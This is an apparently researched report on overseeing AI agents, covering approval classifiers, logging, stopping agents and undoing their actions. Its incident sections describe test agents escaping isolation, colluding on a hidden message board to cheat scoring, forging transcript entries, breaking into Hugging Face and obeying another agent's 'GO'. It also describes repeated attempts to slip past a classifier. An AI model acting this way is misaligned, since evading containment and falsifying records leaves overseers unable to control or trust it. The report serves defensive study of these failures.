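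An agent that is repeatedly blocked may need help, or may be trying to do something it should not. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user instead of relying on the classifier. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier resumes once the user approves the action. This limit also makes it harder for an agent to get past the classifier by trying repeatedly. If a classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions and each attempt were independent, an agent would have a 43% chance of getting one through within three attempts and a 98% chance within 20. These figures are probably too high, because a classifier will often block the same command again for the same reason.

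Some agents run with nobody present to answer. In March, Anthropic said that Claude Code would end such a run when it reached the limit. Its current documentation says that the blocked action does not run but the agent continues working. Continuing saves more of the agent's work but gives a misguided agent more attempts. Ending the run seems safer for high-consequence work. The Australian Signals Directorate and others also recommend that agents stop by default and refer uncertain cases to a person.

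A classifier can block actions without causing many interruptions. Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of conversations include at least one interruption. In most cases, the agent uses the explanation for the block to find another way.

### How often classifiers are wrong

In Anthropic's March results, the full system blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in a set of 10,000 real tool calls by employees, compared with 8.5% for the fast filter alone. The full system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. That is only about nine actions, so the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. The system also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

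When dangerous calls are rare, most blocks can be mistaken even if the false-alarm rate is low. If an agent makes 10,000 calls and ten are harmful, the classifier, at Anthropic's rates, would stop about eight of the harmful calls and about 40 harmless ones. Only one block in six would be justified. The fast filter alone would stop about 850 harmless calls. Because false alarms are so common among blocks, a block sends the agent to look for another method instead of ending the session.

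In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history. Every fix Anthropic had found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits. According to its current documentation, a user's approval must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and normally covers only one action.

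An independent test produced a much worse figure. Ji and colleagues ran Claude Code on 128 requests to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests were deliberately vague about which items the agent could touch. Of the agent's 253 actions that changed something, 142 affected an item outside the permitted set, and 115 of those went ahead, a miss rate of 81.0%. The system also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions. It raised the share of tasks that ended safely and successfully from 29.7% to only 32.8%.

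Ji and colleagues say that their 81% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Several differences help to explain the gap:

- **The test cases.** Anthropic used incidents from ordinary work. Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden items side by side, with similar names, to make the decision difficult.
- **Actions that nobody checked.** The 81% includes 51 harmful file edits that the classifier never received. On the actions it did review, it missed 70.3%.
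- **The standard for an error.** An action counted as harmful if it touched an item outside the answer key's list, even when the user had not clearly excluded that item.

The vagueness also affects the count of false alarms. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a later benchmark for similar decisions, points out that holding an action may be the right choice when nobody knows whether the user authorised it. Anthropic's August finding that 11% were missed differs from both because those commands were clearly dangerous.

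In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much the missing instructions mattered by running newer versions of three coding agents on the same 128 tasks. The classifiers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read. For example, one request asked the agent to remove old files without saying that colleagues' files were off limits.

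Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the request's limits, such as whose files the agent could delete and in which part of the system. On the same recorded actions, the miss rate fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and between 20% and 26% for Codex. The classifiers also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated all the tasks with these sentences, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

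Using a stronger model as the classifier helped much less. Codex and Qwen Code missed no fewer actions. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to do the slower check and the software treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in another test, up from 23.

So a large part of the 81% probably reflects unclear requests, but the classifier still fell short of Anthropic's own rules, which treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under those rules, it should have blocked the deletion of a colleague's files even though the user had not mentioned them.

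Clear limits will also be harder to write in practice. Yang and colleagues took theirs from the answer key, so each was complete and correct, but a real user may forget an important exception. Some classifiers failed to apply even complete and correct limits. In one run, Codex's classifier identified 30 medium-risk actions as having little authorisation but still approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed limited or reversible. A gate should hold an unauthorised action even if it looks minor.

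### Which decisions to leave to people

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. An engineer checking one planned database migration is in a different position from the testers in the study where people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, who were clicking through prompts during another task. Anthropic did not measure how well people review a single planned change, so the advice rests on judgement and on smaller studies such as the one by Hossain and colleagues.

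A sensible arrangement is to use fixed rules to block what should never happen, a classifier to screen routine calls, and a human reviewer for the few calls that could do serious or permanent harm. The reviewer should see those calls even when the classifier labels them safe. Otherwise the reviewer would see only the calls the classifier had flagged and could not correct its misses.

In Claude Code, an operator can set rules that always require a person's approval before certain commands run. But the rules match a command as written, and an agent may get the same result with a different command. A user can also tell the agent not to deploy anything before a review, and the classifier will enforce this. But that instruction can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for any restriction that must hold.

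## Monitoring, logs and stopping a running agent

An approval gate lets most calls through. If one of them turns out to be harmful, or several harmless-looking calls add up to something harmful, the operator can find out only while the agent is running or afterwards. The operator then needs a record of what the agent did and a way to stop it.

### What the record has to show

If a customer complains that the shop's agent refunded the wrong order, an employee should be able to find an entry like this one without asking the agent.

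| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Refund agent 3 |
| For whom? | The employee who assigned it the complaint |
| Under which credential? | A token for refunds of up to $50, valid until 14:10 |
| What did it call? | Refund $40 on order 8813 to the card used for the purchase |
| What changed? | The payment went out, and the order's status became "refunded" |
| Which sub-agents did it start? | One, to read the courier's tracking page |

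The last two rows are easy to leave out. A script may change one file or a thousand, and the call to run it does not show which. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that agents may start sub-agents in ways operators cannot always see, and that tools may act outside the part of the system the operator monitors.

Each agent needs its own identity, or the log cannot show which one acted. The agencies recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic keys and keeping a register of approved agents. Operators should regularly compare the register with the agents that are running, which can reveal a sub-agent nobody knew about.

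The log also has to be readable. Agents produce long chains of reasoning, much of it repetitive, and the agencies caution that the volume makes it hard to find useful information. They want tool use and its results recorded in a form that people can read. One practical option is to write a short entry for each action and keep the full transcript for reference.

Finally, the agent should not be able to write to the log, or it could delete entries as the patching agent did. Keeping the log elsewhere protects old entries, but the agent may still be able to cause false new ones. The shop can catch these by comparing the agent's log with the payment service's own list of refunds.

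### What went unseen at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began during ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and each other. It had also unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of these agents communicated on an improvised message board inside a shared service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test's scoring program did not include the check they were trying to fool.

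Isolation failed first, but OpenAI had several chances to notice. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives most of these dates:

| Date | What staff could see | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert were not aware of the board |
| 27 June | Unusual network scanning, which responders traced to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
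| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of the shared service | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public notice of a break-in, from the day before | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | OpenAI investigated, began stopping the tests and linked its agents to the break-in the next day |

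The agents had a new message board by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI therefore had alerts well before the attack, but the people who received them either did not connect them or did not think they justified stopping the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

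OpenAI also had AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is only modest evidence that they would catch the next incident, because OpenAI made the estimate after studying this breach and improving its monitoring, and it gives no false-alarm rate.

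The agents also tampered with the records. Many aimed to hide evidence of cheating from the scoring program, and some considered deleting the logs in their own sandboxes. Deleting those logs would not have removed the separate transcripts that OpenAI kept outside the sandboxes, but Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of those transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small tests, but they could not rule out having missed more skilful ones. An operator therefore needs a second record from a system that the agent cannot influence.

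The three researchers who investigated spent six days on OpenAI's premises, looked mainly at 7 to 13 July, and could not question the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say that, apart from the redactions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The counts of agents and messages come fairly directly from the message board's data. The account of motives is less certain because it relies on AI models that read over a thousand very long transcripts and were often unreliable.

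Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. If some agents will escape containment anyway, staff need to be able to stop them quickly.

### From an alert to a safe state

Suppose monitoring software detects that the refund agent has sent nine refunds to the same card in a minute. The shop could respond in five steps.

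1. The software pauses the agent, so that it makes no new calls, and alerts an employee.
2. The employee cancels the agent's token and every token derived from it. If nobody answers the alert within a few minutes, the software does this.
3. Staff end any programs and sub-agents that the agent started.
4. They put the shop's systems into a safe state. They check that every payment appears in the order records, so that nobody pays it twice, and give the waiting complaints to employees.
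5. They save the logs and copies of the affected systems, and then investigate. The agent restarts only when a named person approves it.

The first three steps are all ways of "stopping" an agent, but each leaves something that may continue.

| Action | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing the model | New decisions and tool calls by that agent | Scripts it has started, scheduled jobs, queued orders and sub-agents |
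| Ending its processes | Programs on the machines where staff find them | Copies elsewhere, and anyone else who holds its credentials |
| Cancelling its credentials | New requests to services that check those credentials | Programs that need no credential, and accounts that the agent created for itself |

If the agent has written a script that works through 500 refunds, pausing the model does not stop the script, which runs without the model. After the script is ended, another program with a copy of its access token can still issue refunds. Cancelling the token prevents that, but a program that is deleting files on the same computer may not need a token. Staff usually have to pause the model, end the script and cancel the token, and none of these steps recovers money already paid out.

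OpenAI's response shows how much an agent can leave behind. Early on 20 July, responders shut down six groups of programs that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using that family of internal models was shut down. They then found another version of the model and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

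Cancelling known credentials may also not be enough. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access with secrets left over from the earlier activity. Responders have to replace both the credentials and any secret that an agent could use to make new ones.

OpenAI has since changed its rule so that responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The new rule makes a pause the default when responders are uncertain, whereas in June staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. This default suits a laboratory test, where an unnecessary pause wastes time and computing power. A hospital that pauses its scheduling agent also needs employees to take over the appointments, and stopping an agent that controls physical equipment can itself be dangerous.

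Investigators need tools that work during an emergency. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI models to reconstruct an attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. It then used an open-weight model on its own computers, and it advises other companies to have one ready before an incident.

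An operator that only repairs the damage may see the same behaviour again. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers.

### How many alerts are real

As with an approval classifier's blocks, most of a detector's alerts can be false when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an operator's agents take 100,000 actions a day and 10 of them are harmful. The detector catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will then produce 9 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. The share of alerts that are real is:

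**(10 × 0.9) ÷ (10 × 0.9 + 99,990 × 0.01) ≈ 0.9%**

An employee would check about 112 alerts for each real one. A lower false-alarm rate would greatly reduce this work, as this table shows for an employee who spends five minutes on each alert.

| False-alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real | Checking time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
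| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% | 9 hours |
| 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% | 1.6 hours |

At 1%, the operator would need about ten full-time employees just to read alerts. At 0.1%, one or two could manage, though 11 out of 12 alerts would still be false. The detector misses one harmful action a day in every row.

In practice, a detector with fewer false alarms usually catches fewer harmful actions. Suppose that cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% reduces the share of harmful actions caught from 90% to 60%. The stricter detector may still be the better choice if staff have time to check only about 110 alerts a day. They could check all of its alerts and find 6 harmful actions, whereas with the more sensitive detector they could check only about a ninth of the alerts and would find one harmful action on an average day.

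Operators can also group alerts so that people have fewer to review. If the ten harmful actions came from two runs, an employee could review two cases instead of nine alerts. A second, slower check can remove more false alarms before a person sees them. Hugging Face used AI models in this way to sort security signals, and the resulting pattern of alerts first revealed the attack.

AI sorting can understate what agents did wrong. In a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter imagined an employee who handles alerts from hundreds or thousands of agents and sees only AI-written summaries, which may describe the agents' work too favourably. Another commenter quoted a footnote from the investigation about an agent that used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under an innocent description. The AI-written summary of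 the case did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Staff should therefore read some of the original records themselves, including for runs that the AI model considered harmless.

### Damage that is faster than people

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to decide whether a severe alert is false. This response time may be fast enough to interrupt an attack that takes days, but an agent can delete a database long before anyone reads the alert.

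Operators therefore need automatic limits as well as monitoring. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the refund agent send $40 every two seconds. It would make 1,800 payments in an hour, costing the shop $72,000. If the payment service accepts only 20 refunds an hour from this agent, the loss is $800, and staff have time to respond. A limit on the number of calls can't stop a single disastrous call, such as deleting a database, so the operator also needs narrow permissions, an approval gate or a delay before the deletion becomes final.

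The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend both automatic cuts in permissions and rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test if the people it alerts do not respond, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

If every alert automatically stopped an agent, the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would also interrupt about 1,000 harmless actions a day. A mild response, such as making the agent wait or limiting it to read-only access, suits weak evidence because staff can easily reverse it. The operator can save a full shutdown for signs that rarely have an innocent explanation, such as an agent creating an administrator account.

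Someone also has to be available to receive alerts at all hours. The attackers moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. The figures here come from *Measuring agent autonomy*, a set of notes on the study. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does before it returns control to the user.

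People who trust the agent more also interrupt it more, perhaps because the way they oversee it changes. A new user who approves each action can refuse a bad one and has little need to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and points out that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both readings fit the figures, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

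The data cannot show whether those users were watching. A user may let a turn run because the work is good or because they are away from the screen. An interruption may stop a dangerous command or just add a requirement the user forgot to mention. The data also do not show how much harm either form of oversight prevented.

There are other reasons for caution about the trend. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, and Anthropic notes that part of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. People who disliked working with the agent probably left before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic followed whole sessions only in Claude Code. For agents that other companies built on its models, it could examine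 only isolated actions, not how they fitted together.

Agents also get harder to monitor as they work for longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Few people will watch a screen closely for that long. The agent can help by stopping to ask, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it. But an agent may fail to ask when it matters most, as happened at PocketOS.

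### Teams in which nobody checks

When several agents share a job, each one's log may look fine while the combined result is dangerous. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up for lower costs.

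In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 points with two less capable models. On a second task, building a news recommender meant to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An operator therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from the same team's work on another task.

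The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, for example, teams did all three less often than single agents did. In a statistical analysis across all five models, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The evidence was weaker for the news recommender, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

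Giving one agent clear responsibility helped. In the sepsis task, the manager appointed one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change any file. This raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over an ordinary team. A written safety specification from the manager raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32, compared with a 24-point advantage for a single agent. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped with some models but not others.

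More communication between agents can make matters worse. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated because it recognised it should not harm a real company's systems. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

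Operators can apply the sepsis result to monitoring by testing the team's combined output as well as logging what each member does. A coder's log might show that a module meets its specification, while only a test of the whole program would reveal that the program sends sick patients home. The log should also record which agent or person is responsible for that test.

Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently. The safety lead in their study also had write access to every file, which conflicts with least privilege. An operator could instead let the lead read everything, run tests and block a release, but leave repairs to the agents responsible for each part. The study did not test this narrower role, which might work less well if those agents again treat the problem as someone else's.

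## Undoing what an agent has done

After staff stop an agent, they still have to repair what it did. How much they can repair depends largely on what the operator set up beforehand, such as saved copies of the data or a delay before payments become final. In the expected-loss formula, these preparations raise r, the recoverable share of a loss.

### What counts as reversible

An action is reversible in a given state if some sequence of available actions can then restore that state. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from research on automated planning. Reversibility therefore depends on the circumstances as well as the action. Deleting a file, for example, can be reversible when a backup exists and irreversible when it doesn't.

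Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agents' actions into four classes:

- Some actions change nothing, such as reading a file or searching the web.
- A reversible action has an exact inverse. An agent that creates a file can delete it again.
- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a compensating action can offset its effect. An agent can cancel a ticket and pay a fee.
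- An irreversible action has no inverse, and nothing offsets it at an acceptable cost. Deleting the only copy of some data is an example.

Five common actions show how much the circumstances matter.

| Action | Usual class | What can change the class |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file | Reversible, if the old version survives | A colleague edits the file afterwards, or a customer relies on the wrong version |
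| Dropping (deleting) a database | Irreversible without a copy, mostly reversible with one | The copy is old, or the agent has deleted that too |
| Making a payment | Compensable, if the recipient returns the money | The shop can cancel a payment that the bank has not yet sent, but a thief will not return one that has settled |
| Sending an email | Compensable, with a correction | An email in the outbox is still reversible, while one that reveals a diagnosis is irreversible |
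| Publishing a secret | Irreversible | Replacing a leaked password prevents further use of it, but nobody can replace a medical history |

Researchers disagree about how to classify some actions. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) treats any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. The stricter rule is safer for an operator that cannot check what each email says, but it will delay many harmless emails.

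Waghmare and Sufi also say that exact restoration is possible only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever undoes the action already has permission to write that state back, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. For example, an audit log might still have a customer's old address, but restoring it won't bring back a parcel that has already gone to the wrong one.

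A tool's class can't be reliably judged from its name because it also depends on the arguments. The same database tool may read a table in one call and erase it in the next. Waghmare and Sufi warn that even a query beginning with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, may call a function that changes something. During their review, an AI assistant proposed the "no effect" class for a browser's search tool, overlooking an option to save the results to a file.

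An action's class can also change over time. In *MemTX*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give every tool a fixed label, but they acknowledge that this doesn't account for a refund that becomes final when it settles.

An agent's action can also be harder to undo once other people have responded to it. If a pricing agent lists a $400 sofa at $4, the shop can restore the price in seconds. But if 30 customers have already bought one, the shop has to cancel their orders or give up $11,880.

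### Saving the earlier state

The simplest way to undo a change is to restore a saved copy. A snapshot records a system's whole state at one moment, and a version history keeps each version of a file. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) notes that modern file systems, databases and software release tools all have some way of returning to an earlier state.

A restore has to cover everything that changed together. A software release may include new program files, new settings and changes to a database. If staff restore the old program but leave the new settings, the old program may not run. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* describes a release system that treats all these parts as one bundle and reverts each of them.

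Undoing an agent's work also involves restoring its context, which records what it has done. If staff restore the files but not the context, the model may continue as though its edits were still there. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns the context and the environment to the same checkpoint. The system also keeps notes from the failed attempt, so the agent can learn from the mistake without repeating it.

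### Delaying the final effect

Snapshots can't reverse a payment, because the recipient's bank account is outside the operator's control. The shop can instead delay sending the payment. If refunds go out at six each evening, an employee can cancel a wrong one before then without asking the customer for anything. Email drafts also leave time to catch mistakes, as does the 48-hour delay that Railway introduced for deleted storage.

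A delay helps only if somebody checks the queue, and the right length depends on how quickly they would notice a mistake. Suppose the shop's staff notice half of all wrong refunds within an hour and 90% within a day. Holding refunds for a day instead of an hour would let them cancel 90% of the wrong ones instead of half, but every customer with a valid claim would wait a day for the money. The shop might hold only refunds above $200 for that long.

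Software can also replace an irreversible action with a reversible one. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents that repairs cloud services. When an agent asks to delete a file, the software moves the file to a backup volume instead. The system refuses destructive actions that it cannot make recoverable.

### Transactions and sagas

Databases have a stronger tool, the transaction, which groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. A program that moves $100 between two accounts subtracts it from one, adds it to the other and then commits, which makes both changes final. If anything fails before the commit, the database discards both changes.

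Database transactions suit agents less well than they suit banks. A transaction can't be rolled back after it commits. Waghmare and Sufi tested a database tool that committed each change before it returned a result, so a later rollback command had no effect. A transaction also normally covers only one database, whereas an agent's task may involve editing files, updating a database and calling a web service, as *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out.

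Agents are also slow. A database may lock the records in a transaction so that nobody else can change them. This causes little trouble when the transaction lasts milliseconds, but an agent may think for minutes while other agents wait. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of agents on tasks that touched the same data. With locks, the agents deadlocked, each waiting for the other, an average of 0.81 times per trial, and they finished only 1.04 times as fast as agents working one after the other.

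*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed a way around this for long database jobs. A saga splits the job into a sequence of smaller transactions, each of which commits and releases its locks as soon as it finishes. Each transaction has a compensating transaction, and if the job fails partway, the system runs the compensating transactions for those already completed.

Suppose an agent is booking a flight, a hotel and a hire car for a trip, and the car company has no cars left. The software undoes the completed steps, starting with the last one.

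| Order | Action | Result | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book the flight | Succeeds, $400 | $400 |
| 2 | Book the hotel | Succeeds, $300 | $700 |
| 3 | Hire the car | Fails | $700 |
| 4 | Cancel the hotel | Full refund | $400 |
| 5 | Cancel the flight | Refund, less a $50 fee | $50 |

An agent should undo its steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If it booked a flight and then a hotel room at a discount for the airline's customers, cancelling the flight first might make the hotel charge the full price before the agent could cancel the room.

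The saga leaves the traveller with no bookings and $50 less than before, so it has compensated for the flight without restoring the earlier state. Other people can also see each step as soon as it commits. The airline may have turned another passenger away while the agent held the seat.

Choosing the order of steps carefully can reduce the cost of undoing them. If the car company has no cars for one trip in ten, booking the flight first costs an average of $5 per trip in cancellation fees. An agent that tries the car first avoids those fees. Zhai and colleagues recommend leaving irreversible steps until late in a task for the same reason.

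They also argue that a better planner cannot remove the harm from an irreversible action that conflicts with the user's wishes. This follows almost directly from their definition of "irreversible", and it applies only after the agent has acted. Before acting, a better planner might still ask the user or choose a different order.

The experiments address the more practical problem of how far back to go when a user changes the request midway. The method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, undoes the work from there and keeps everything before it. In tests with simulated tools, the results were about as good as those from starting again, which discarded 14.6 times as many steps.

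### When the confirmation never arrives

A saga works only if the software can determine which steps succeeded. Suppose the car company accepts the booking but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent may hire a second car if it tries again, but if it assumes the booking failed, it will cancel the flight and hotel, and the traveller may still have to pay for the car.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 simulated office and computing tasks, such as renewing a subscription or sending a wire transfer. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. On the tasks they could do, they recovered from a lost confirmation 46.7% of the time. When the software simply sent the request again, it duplicated the action in 53.3% of trials. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, recovered 21.5% of the time with simple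 retries.

The best remedy was to have the software attach a key to each request and the receiving service ignore a second request with the same key. Only three of the 12 services supported this at first, and the commercial models recovered 33.2% of the time. When Sah and colleagues added support to all 12, recovery rose to 97.2% and the duplicates stopped. For an operator choosing a payment provider, support for these keys probably matters more than the choice of model.

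Interruptions partway through a change were much harder to handle. On four tasks where this could happen, three of the four recovery methods never succeeded. The fourth, which checked the system's state before retrying, recovered 25.9% of the time. All its successes came from one task, where the agent could see the unfinished result and continue from it.

These figures are mainly about retrying safely, because Sah and colleagues left snapshots and sagas out of the comparison. They also did not test what happens when a compensating step fails. In the business trip example, the hotel's cancellation page might be down, and the software would have to keep trying or pass the problem to a person.

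### Capturing the information before the act

Some actions destroy the information needed to undo them. After an agent runs the command DROP DATABASE, the list of tables and every row are gone, and no amount of reasoning by the model will bring them back. CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues built to let several agents share one environment, therefore requires every undoable tool to have three parts:

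1. **Prepare** runs immediately before the action and saves whatever the undo will need. For a database, it copies the structure and all the rows.
2. **Execute** carries out the action.
3. **Reverse** is a script that uses the saved material to restore the earlier state. It is ready before the action runs, so nobody has to write it during an emergency.

Tools that send outside email or make payments have no reverse script. CoAgent marks these tools as unrecoverable and holds each call until every agent ahead of the caller in a fixed order has finished. By then, no earlier agent can make a change that would require undoing the email or payment.

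In one test, CoAgent started with no tools on a cloud system and built them as needed for 71 tasks. It ended with 12 tools that could change something, and each had a reverse script that ran. This is encouraging, but cloud systems are unusually easy to undo because much of their state consists of settings that software can record and reapply. CoAgent also deletes the saved material when an agent's session ends, so it cannot repair errors noticed after that. An operator who wants longer protection has to pay to store the copies, and copying a very large database before each risky command may be too slow.

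### What undo adds to an agent's performance

Chen and colleagues tested whether undo helps agents repair failing cloud services. Their system, STRATUS, saves the current state, runs up to 20 commands and then scores the service's condition by combining alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. If the score is worse than before, the software undoes the commands in reverse order and the agent can try another repair.

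With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 problems. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Retries with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

Retrying alone helped very little because each failed repair left the service in worse condition for the next attempt. Undo let every attempt start from the original fault. The test was small, and a model newer than GPT-4o might need fewer attempts.

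Chen and colleagues also prove that STRATUS never leaves a service worse than it found it, but the proof assumes that undo is perfect and that only one agent makes changes at a time. They concede that perfect undo is hard to achieve. The score also misses harm that doesn't set off an alert, as could happen if an agent leaked customer data or deleted a rarely used record.

Most research on agents pays little attention to recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep memories and other records between tasks. Only 27 works, or 6%, offered any form of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The figure of 27 may overstate how many offer rollback, because it includes systems that can only correct their own memory. According to the survey, the ability to undo outside effects, such as a payment, is rarer still.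 The survey covers research on agents, but operators can also use the ordinary recovery features of their file systems and databases.

### Rating tools by whether someone can undo them

An operator could use reversibility to decide which actions need approval. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools on 20 Model Context Protocol servers and suggested a rule for each class.

| Class | Tools | Suggested rule |
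|---|---|---|
| No effect | 333 | The agent may act alone |
| Restorable | 31 | The agent may act, then notify someone |
| Compensable | 18 | The agent asks, or stays within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | 39 | The agent asks every time |
| Irreversible | 115 | The agent never acts on its own authority |

"Hard to recover" covers actions that need another person or an outside process to repair, including changes to access rights. Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are classed as irreversible and 15% as restorable. An unrated tool counts as irreversible until someone shows otherwise.

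The ratings are drafts that the researchers produced with AI assistance, and their own check gives reason for caution. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI model proposed, and assigned a class to 148 of them. Only 75 of these classes matched the draft ratings, and 67 of the other 73 were more severe. Of the 31 tools that the draft labeled "restorable", Sufi kept only one in that class. Some differences arose because the rules were unclear, for example about whether to count a notification that an outsider might see.

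Waghmare and Sufi then replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where a guard using these classes would have paused for approval. Once an agent had read any data, the guard also treated every action that could send data out as irreversible unless the destination was on an approved list.

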